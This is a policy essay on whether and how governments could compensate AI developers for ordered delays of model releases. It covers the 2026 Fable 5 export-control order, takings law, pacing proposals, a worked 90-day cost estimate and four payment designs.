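The revenue the companies gave up is hard to estimate. They could not openly sell a method for breaking encryption, and the commercial value of such research probably comes mostly from the reputation it brings and what the company learns about its models. Both companies also promised to move their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. That will cost money, but any company that relies on the older encryption will have to make the same change.

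The government's reward was public praise. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, calling the companies' cooperation with the government "essential to America's commercial leadership". The companies would have had a legal right to claim compensation if officials had placed a secrecy order on a patent application. But a company cannot normally patent a weakness in someone else's cryptography, so that law is unlikely to help.

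The public may not know about every case. VandeHei writes that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. It could also have kept any payments secret, as the CIA did with Hagelin, though nothing so far suggests that it has made any.

### Whether a developer could recover its losses

Lawyers who wrote about the June order mostly asked whether it was legal. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Rozenshtein's article and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* do not discuss whether Anthropic could recover its losses. But their arguments about legality affect any claim for money.

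The main dispute is over whether access to Fable 5 counts as an "export". Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 receive only its answers, not the model itself. Harvard Law Review therefore calls treating access as an export "a considerable stretch", and notes that regulators have treated cloud computing as a service that the rules do not cover. The government could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers.

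Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible, because some answers might be controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon. He still doubts this would justify cutting off every foreign user. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover such access.

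A court that agreed with Anthropic would probably cancel the order but not award damages. To get money, Anthropic would most likely have to claim a taking, which would require accepting that officials had acted within their powers. It could not easily make its best argument against the order and its best argument for compensation in the same case.

Anthropic would have one advantage over earlier claimants under the takings test, because it had little reason to expect the restriction. The owners of the Barnwell nuclear plant knew they needed an operating licence, and Nvidia's AI chips had been subject to export controls since 2022. But no export control had applied to Anthropic's models, and in May 2025 the Trump administration had announced it was scrapping a Biden-era rule that would have covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

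The rest of the test favours the government. The order lasted less than three weeks, Anthropic kept its models, and the government did not take them for its own use. Officials could also say that they never stopped Anthropic from serving Americans. Anthropic could fairly reply that nobody could have built a reliable system for checking users' nationality in 90 minutes. But it does not seem to have made any claim, and suing would be risky while the Commerce Department can reimpose the controls at any time.

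OpenAI would have an even weaker case over GPT-5.6. It received a request rather than an order, and the White House denies that it approved or disapproved the release, so the government could argue that OpenAI chose to wait. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have a stronger claim over the cryptography research, since the NSA disputes that it asked for a pause.

The only lawsuit that followed the June order came from a customer. Legion, a Californian company that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June because it relied on Fable 5 and employed Canadians who worked from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to Thubron, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and did not seek money. The government lifted the controls eight days later. A claim for money would probably have failed,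 as NL Industries' claim did over its casks for shipping spent fuel to Barnwell.

Customers can protect themselves better by negotiating contracts that reduce their fees if a government order makes a model unavailable, and that specify who pays for any safeguards the government requires, as Spencer Fane advises. If many customers do this, the next shutdown will cost the developer fees that customers now have to keep paying.

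## How a payment for a delayed AI release could work

Anthropic and OpenAI bore the cost of holding back their models in 2026, and developers would continue to bear it under the main proposals for slowing AI. Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for paying a developer to delay a release. But the cost of a delay can be roughly estimated, and economists have studied how the promise of compensation changes what people build.

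### Proposals to slow AI

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan for a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace of progress generally (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Compensation is not one of them. The speed limit would require a company to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026, *AI*), citing Reuters, puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days.

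Anthropic has begun with its own 14-day wait. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), it also postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Amodei describes such steps as voluntary and writes that Anthropic has given up revenue for its mission "at many points".

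Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules for it, and to ban superintelligence permanently. In their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they propose prison sentences of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty" for violators, but do not mention compensation for companies that comply.

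Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that would affect owners of AI chips as well as developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban the largest training runs and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 advanced chips, together worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities. The researchers concede that this would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they propose no payment in the main text. Chip owners might have a better takings claim than developers, because inspectors would have continuing physical access to their property.

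*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests rules that would reduce developers' losses instead of reimbursing them. One option would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. That would leave 5 per cent for developing more capable models, but companies could keep selling their existing ones. They might even earn more at first if enough customers wanted the extra capacity.

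Some proposals involve public money but do not pay for delay. Axios (2025) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked Congress for a 25 per cent tax credit for AI security research. Companies would have to spend more than in the previous year and publish their findings, so the credit would reward safety work whether or not they delayed a release. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, calls for public ownership of the two companies if investors lose faith in them, but opposes a "golden parachute" for those investors.

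People on online forums have come closer to suggesting compensation. One asked whether donors could pay AI researchers to sign contracts not to do similar work elsewhere. Another expected that dismantling the chip supply chain would mean expensive compensation for the companies in it.

### What a 90-day delay would cost

Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year and expects a new model to add 10 per cent, or $5 billion. Half of the extra revenue would be profit. The government delays the release by 90 days:

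lost revenue = $5 billion × 90 ÷ 365 = $1.23 billion

lost profit = $1.23 billion × 50% = $616 million

A 60-day delay would cost $411 million in profit. Both figures assume that the model would have sold at its full rate from the first day, and that the delay has no effect on anything else the company sells. A better estimate would be:

loss = profit lost during the delay − profit recovered later + profit lost to rivals − value of internal use

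The table adds an assumption for each of these. It assumes that customers postpone a fifth of their planned purchases instead of cancelling them, and that a rival takes 2 per cent of the developer's existing business, worth $1 billion in revenue, for a year. It also assumes that the developer meanwhile saves $1 million a day by using the new model for its own work.

| Step | Change ($ millions) | Loss so far ($ millions) |
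|---|---|---|
| Profit lost during the 90 days | | 616 |
| Purchases that customers postpone | −123 | 493 |
| Existing customers who leave for a year | +500 | 993 |
| Internal use of the model | −90 | 903 |

The number of customers who leave affects the loss most and is also the hardest figure to predict. If those customers stayed away for a second year, the loss would rise by another $500 million. According to Constantin, Amodei wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A developer that expected to lead its rivals by four months would spend three of those months waiting.

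If the government delayed every leading developer equally, customers would have less reason to switch. Without the $500 million, the loss in the table falls to $403 million. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) similarly argues that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Internal use of the held-back model could be worth far more than $1 million a day. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security, treats internal use as one of four markets for AI, alongside businesses, consumers and governments. A developer that used the model to write software or run its own operations might recover much of its loss.

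Amodei's waiting period would restrict research rather than sales. The developer could sell the new model immediately but could not use it to help build the next one. If this delayed the next model by 30 days, and that model would also have earned $2.5 billion a year in profit, the developer would lose about $205 million.

The developer's loss also depends on its profit margin. If the developer has already paid for computing power that it cannot use for anything else, it loses close to the full $1.23 billion during the delay. If it can use that capacity to serve more customers with older models, the loss could be less than $616 million.

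Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay. The company's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh. But this is weak evidence that the delay cost the company little, because investors may have been hoping for a law that would slow its rivals too.

### How compensation changes what firms build

Economists studied this problem for land before it arose for AI. *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) finds that when a government's decision to take land for a public project does not depend on how the owner uses it, paying the owner nothing is efficient and full compensation is inefficient. An owner who expects full compensation has no reason to avoid putting up an expensive building where the government may need a road.

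A developer could make the same mistake. Suppose it can add a feature to a model for $100 million, and the feature will bring in $130 million if the government allows the release. There is a 30 per cent chance that the government will block the model, with or without the feature. Without compensation, the developer can expect the feature to bring in $91 million on average, so it does not build it. With full compensation, it is certain to receive $130 million, so it builds the feature, even though the investment loses $9 million on average before compensation.

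Blume and colleagues also considered owners who can influence the government's decision. A developer often can, because it chooses how dangerous its model will be. Suppose it can build either of two versions:

| Version | Profit if released | Chance of a block | Expected profit without compensation | Expected profit with full compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hacking abilities | $600 million | 50% | $300 million | $600 million |
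| Limited hacking abilities | $450 million | 0% | $450 million | $450 million |

The developer builds the safer version without compensation, but full compensation leads it to build the riskier one, and taxpayers then pay $300 million on average. This moral hazard is a stronger objection to compensation for AI than for land because the developer's choice can also endanger other people.

Blume and colleagues concluded that neither full nor zero compensation is generally efficient in such cases. With zero compensation, a developer may try to make its model too important to withdraw, for example by rushing it into hospitals and banks before officials have finished testing it.

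A fixed payment helps with the first problem, since the developer gets nothing extra for adding a feature to a model that the government may block. But it only partly solves the second. If the government paid $200 million for any blocked model, the riskier version would be worth $400 million on average, still less than the safer one. If it paid more than $300 million, the riskier version would be worth more.

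Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argues that uncertainty about government action is in many ways like other uncertainty, which markets normally handle. On this view, a developer should prepare for a government delay as it prepares for a competitor's launch, perhaps by keeping more cash or relying less on a single release. This is reasonable for a predictable waiting period, but less convincing for a sudden order against one company, because an insurer would find it very hard to estimate its likelihood.

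*Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* challenges the idea that compensation must cause overinvestment. In the paper, landowners pay the taxes that fund the compensation, and the effects of the taxes and the compensation on their investment cancel out. The effects would not cancel out if general taxes funded compensation for AI developers, because developers pay only a small part of those taxes. Compensation could work better if developers paid into their own fund and contributed more for more valuable models.

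Shavell (2024) studies a problem closer to AI than land is. In the model, the state may discover that an activity is harmful, and people can spend money to make harm less likely. A payment scheme for AI should not discourage such spending. A developer that tested its model carefully should therefore receive more than one that skipped the tests, even if both lost the same amount of sales.

Governments can also reduce the losses a new rule causes without paying anyone. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow 2003) includes exemptions for earlier investments and delayed implementation among the options. For example, Congress could apply a waiting period only to models whose training began after the law passed. Developers could then plan for the cost, but the rule would not cover dangerous models already trained or in training.

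### Reasons to pay

If a delay protects everybody, it seems unfair to make one company's shareholders bear the whole cost. This argument for compensation is strongest when officials single out one developer while others keep selling similar models, as Anthropic said happened in June 2026. It is weaker when a rule covers the whole industry, because each company also benefits from its rivals' delay. Investors in AI also know that governments may restrict it, which weakens the argument further. The owners of the Barnwell nuclear plant similarly knew they might not get a licence.

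Payment could make developers more willing to report problems. A developer usually learns what its model can do before the government does. If reporting a dangerous ability will cost the company $616 million, its managers may be tempted to report it late or not to look for it. Amodei's embedded evaluators and the duty CNAS recommends to disclose severe risks would both reduce this temptation without any payment. But evaluators can miss things, and employees may be more willing to help them if the company will not lose a large sum as a result.

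Having to pay compensation might also restrain officials. An agency that had to find $616 million for a 90-day delay would have a reason to ask whether 30 days would be enough. However, an agency with a small budget might allow the release of a dangerous model because it could not afford to stop it. Officials could also avoid paying by making an informal request, as Germany did when it stopped arms deliveries to Saudi Arabia without revoking the licences. A compensation law would therefore have to cover requests as well as orders, perhaps by requiring officials to put every request in writing.

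### Reasons not to pay

Governments do not normally pay companies to avoid causing harm. A factory gets nothing for obeying a pollution limit, for example. The same reasoning applies to a developer that left reasonable safeguards out of a model that helps criminals break into banks. It applies less well if the model has good safeguards and officials only want to delay its release while banks repair their software, because part of the danger then comes from the banks' own mistakes.

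The risk of lawsuits makes compensation harder to justify. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Suppose an immediate release would carry a 1 per cent chance of $20 billion in damages, and a 90-day delay would remove that risk. The delay would save the developer $200 million on average, so the government should subtract that amount from any payment.

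Paying only part of the loss would limit moral hazard, the incentive to build riskier models because the government covers the loss. In the example with two versions of a model, the developer earns more from the safer version as long as compensation covers less than half of the lost profit. The right share would vary by model, and officials would not know it in advance, so they should also refuse to pay developers that skipped agreed safety tests.

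A developer would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the sales it lost to a delay. To check its claim, officials could ask for the forecasts it gave its board and lenders before the delay. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so it would be risky for the company to tell investors that a delay hardly mattered while claiming hundreds of millions of dollars for it. Even honest forecasts can be too optimistic, though, especially for a product that nobody has used.

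The most serious practical objection is that someone else may release a similar model. Fortune (2026) cites experts who say a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the problem worse because nobody can recall them and users can remove their safeguards. If a rival released an equivalent model 30 days into a 90-day delay, about $411 million of the $616 million payment would buy almost no security.

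Foreign developers limit how long an American delay can be useful. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. But the AI Futures Project argues that a pause would slow Chinese companies too, since they would have weaker American models to copy or steal. Even a short delay can be valuable if defenders use it to fix security flaws, but the government should be able to stop paying as soon as a comparable model appears elsewhere.

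### Four ways to pay

| Design | Who pays | What determines the amount | When the developer gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed daily fee | Taxpayers | A rate in the law | During the delay |
| Proved loss | Taxpayers | Evidence of lost profit | After the delay, perhaps years later |
| Purchase of restricted access | Taxpayers | A negotiated price for using the model | During the delay |
| Industry pool | AI developers | The pool's rules | Soon after the delay begins, if the pool has enough money |

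The simplest option is a fixed daily fee. Congress could set it at one ten-thousandth of the developer's previous year's revenue. The company in the example would receive $5 million a day, or $450 million for 90 days, which is about half of its $903 million loss. A company with revenue of $1 billion would receive $100,000 a day. Developers would not have to prove what they had lost, and they could not raise the fee by exaggerating a model's prospects.

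A developer could announce an unfinished model and collect the fee while completing it, so outside evaluators would have to confirm that the model was ready for release. Payment should begin only after an official order or request, because otherwise taxpayers would pay for delays that companies chose themselves. Anthropic decided to postpone its next model without any payment and may extend the delay if its safety work is not going well enough by January.

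Compensating proved losses would be more accurate but slower. James Constant could not show that anyone would have bought his invention, but if the government eventually allows an AI release, the developer's sales will show how much demand there was. If the model adds $3 billion a year instead of the $5 billion the developer forecast, the profit lost over 90 days is about $370 million, not $616 million. The government could pay part of the forecast loss during the delay and settle the rest a year after release.

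Sales after release would still be imperfect evidence. Rivals might catch up during the delay and reduce demand, which would make sales understate the loss. The developer could also offer temporary discounts to make demand look higher. If the government never allowed the release, there would be no sales to measure.

The government could instead pay the developer to offer the model only to organisations that could use it for defence, such as hospitals, power companies and the makers of important software. This is the easiest payment to justify, because the public gets defensive work as well as a delay. This arrangement would suit a model that is good at finding security flaws much better than one whose main danger is helping people make biological weapons.

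But this design would give the government privileged access to a powerful tool, which it might want to keep for its own cyberattacks. It could keep extending the contract for that reason and call each extension a security measure. As the Pentagon's contract for IKONOS images showed, buying exclusive rights can also leave outsiders with no order to challenge in court. A contract for an AI model should therefore have a fixed end date, and officials should have to publish their reasons for renewing it.

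An industry pool would move the cost from taxpayers to developers. If companies with a combined annual revenue of $150 billion contributed 0.5 per cent of their revenue, the pool would collect $750 million a year, enough to cover one loss of $616 million. Rivals that gained customers from a delay would help to compensate the delayed company. If the government delayed several companies at once, the pool might run out of money, but those companies would also lose fewer customers to each other.

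Each company's contribution to the pool would have to depend on how risky the company was, or careful developers would pay for reckless ones. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns against policies that systematically put more cautious labs at a disadvantage. But someone would have to judge each company's risk, and the companies would dispute the result. Foreign developers of open-weight models would probably contribute nothing, although they could gain as much from an American delay as any member of the pool.

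Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors that agree to delay products and share the losses can look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support, and CNAS wants officials to clarify when AI companies may work together on safety. It would be safer if a government agency decided which releases to delay and for how long, and the pool only collected and paid out the money.
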